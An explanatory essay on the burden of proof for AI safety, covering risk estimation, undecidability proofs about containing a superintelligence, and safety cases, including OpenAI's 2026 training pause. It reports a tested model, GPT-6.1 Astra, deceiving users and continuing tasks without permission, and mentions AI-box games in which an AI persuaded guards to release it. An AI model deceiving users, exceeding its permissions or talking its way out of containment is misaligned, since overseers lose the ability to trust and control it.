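In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can count past house fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but an AI catastrophe has no record to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so a figure such as 2 per cent is just somebody's judgement. A good forecasting record doesn't help much, because forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated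 disasters a 1 per cent chance. If she is right, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens; if the true figure is 0.1 per cent, that chance is 90 per cent. Even if no disaster occurs, it is hard to tell which figure was correct.

This objection applies equally to someone who is 90 per cent sure that limits will keep everyone safe. It also leaves governments to decide without a probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make society more resilient, which would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or small.

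### The case for burdening developers

Some people go further and treat the lack of a reliable number as good news. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press either. Alexander replies that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what would happen, and that would be a poor reason to relax.

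History doesn't give either side a default estimate of the risk, because the estimate depends on which cases are counted. Alexander notes that about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Anyone who uses either list has to argue that AI belongs on it. Listing harmless possibilities doesn't show that the risk is low either. If aliens were coming to Earth, they might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but thinking up 99 peaceful stories wouldn't show that the chance of a hostile visit is one in a hundred.

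Alexander's own method has problems too. He would give a 50 per cent probability to a statement he knew nothing about, but three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as AI killing people, enslaving them or leaving them alone, can't each have a probability of 50 per cent. His estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction is the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But he is right that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the issue, because a government that lets training continue is acting as though the risk were low enough to accept.

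In a 2017 blog post, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticised people who choose a favourite hypothesis and put the whole burden of proof on its rival. He called them "vulgopopperians", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who noted that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Two of his colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had treated superintelligence like the black swan, arguing that people could assume nobody would build one within a century or so until somebody did.

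Häggström imagines an opponent who reverses this rule. She argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some provable obstacle, and that people should assume superintelligence is within reach until somebody identifies that obstacle. Häggström thinks the two rules are equally arbitrary. "Superintelligence by 2100" and "no superintelligence by 2100" don't have the asymmetry that exists between a claim about one swan and a claim about all swans, so people should weigh the evidence for each in the same way.

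Removing an unfair default about belief doesn't by itself put the burden of proof on developers. Häggström's exchange with Dubhashi about the Large Hadron Collider is more useful for arguing that they should bear it. Dubhashi had compared fears of AI to the fear that the collider would produce a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had published strong reasons to think the collider safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

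How strong such reasons have to be depends on what is at stake. Let *B* be what people gain if an AI is safe, *L* what they lose if it isn't, and *p* the probability that it isn't. Building the AI is better than never building it only if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which means *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, *B*, the risk has to be below 1 per cent for building to be worthwhile on average. Even a lower risk may be too high if waiting would reduce it. Suppose the risk is 0.5 per cent today, and that a delay would lose a twentieth of the benefits but cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. Building now is then worth 0.50*B* on average, and waiting is worth 0.85*B*. If developers learned nothing during the delay, a twentieth of the benefits would be lost with no reduction in risk, and that loss could include the lives of people whom a safe AI would have cured.

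The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. The ban would remain if that consensus never formed.

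Many countries already require a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas for most furniture a regulator must show that the product is dangerous. But a developer can't try out a superintelligence on a small part of the world first, the way drug companies test a medicine on a few volunteers. Without trials, scientists might never agree that one is safe, so opponents can reasonably describe the proposal as a permanent ban. The proposal would also restrain only the developers who obeyed it.

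### Why no method can check every program

A developer who accepts the burden can't meet it with an all-purpose safety test. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, show this by building on Turing's theorem about whether programs stop. They imagine a checker that takes any program and its input, and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people. The proof that no such checker can exist goes like this:

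1. Take any program *T*, with its input, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T*, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. Run the checker on the new program. If the result is "harmful", *T* stops. If the result is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
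5. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a superintelligence whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise letting it act. That would require the checker, because a superintelligence could run any program, including the one in step 2.

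Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which is about what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. This holds even for a property as simple as accepting exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could be sure of recognising a harmful program, or even a superintelligent one.

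Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that containment also depends on how a program works, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't rule out a test for whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, for example, because anyone can count them. Two programs might give identical outputs even though one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where somebody could read it. Only the other program is contained, so Fox thinks Rice's theorem can't settle whether a general test for containment is possible. This objection doesn't affect the five-step proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

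Fox still expects that no general test exists. He bases this partly on five games in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement over text chat, and succeeded in three. These results are a reason to worry about human guards, but they have little bearing on what an algorithm can determine.

### Building only what people can check

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer could run only the programs that such a checker proved harmless. This would block every harmful program, along with some harmless ones.

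A problem with no general solution can also have many solvable cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple kind of computer. The best five-state program they knew of ran for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others of the same size seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record-holder was the best. The six-state case is still unsolved.

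A developer only has to check the program it wants to run, not every possible program, and it can design that program so that it can be checked. Engineers likewise build bridges whose loads they can calculate. In formal verification, programmers prove that a program meets an exact specification. Alfonseca and colleagues give train scheduling as an example, but they doubt that the approach could work for a superintelligence, because the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics and poverty, need a general-purpose programming language and information about the whole world.

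To prove that an AI won't harm people, a developer would need an exact definition of harm and an exact model of what the AI's actions would lead to. Getting this information about the whole world is a bigger obstacle than the programming language, since people have proved that particular programs written in general-purpose languages are correct. Fox thinks proof may be possible for certain systems and narrower aims, such as letting people switch a machine off.

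Current AI models were not designed for this kind of proof. Developers train them rather than write them, and the result is billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can fully work out. Insisting on provable systems might mean giving up the methods that have produced the most capable models. A developer could instead prove something about a simple barrier around the model, such as a limit on how much text can get out, but that text might still persuade somebody to remove the barrier.

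### Safety cases

People already use a lot of software without proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet everyone uses phones. In dangerous industries, engineers often work to a standard between this everyday trust and mathematical proof by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. After an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit safety cases. An operator may not run its platform without an accepted case.

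An AI developer might argue that a training run won't lead to serious harm because the model is too weak to cause it, because safeguards would prevent it, or because the model wouldn't try. Technical limits would be evidence of weakness, and limited goals would be evidence that the model wouldn't try. A developer that relied on weakness alone would need a new argument once the model became strong enough to cause serious harm.

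OpenAI moved towards this approach after the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also applied the same burden of proof to individual security alerts. When its monitors raise an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever triggered the alert.

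OpenAI made broader proposals in September. On the 22nd, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported the company's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Six days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because every new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

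At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had deceived users more than its predecessor and had continued tasks without asking permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thought safety cases would be a vast improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he didn't know whether they would be enough. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

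On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. To cross the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also want common standards because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says it took that risk when it stopped training its most capable models in September.

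The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds using various tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among ten options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

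Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. The body could give them a common measure, but unless someone independent can check the evidence and reject a safety case, the companies will decide for themselves whether they have met the burden of proof.
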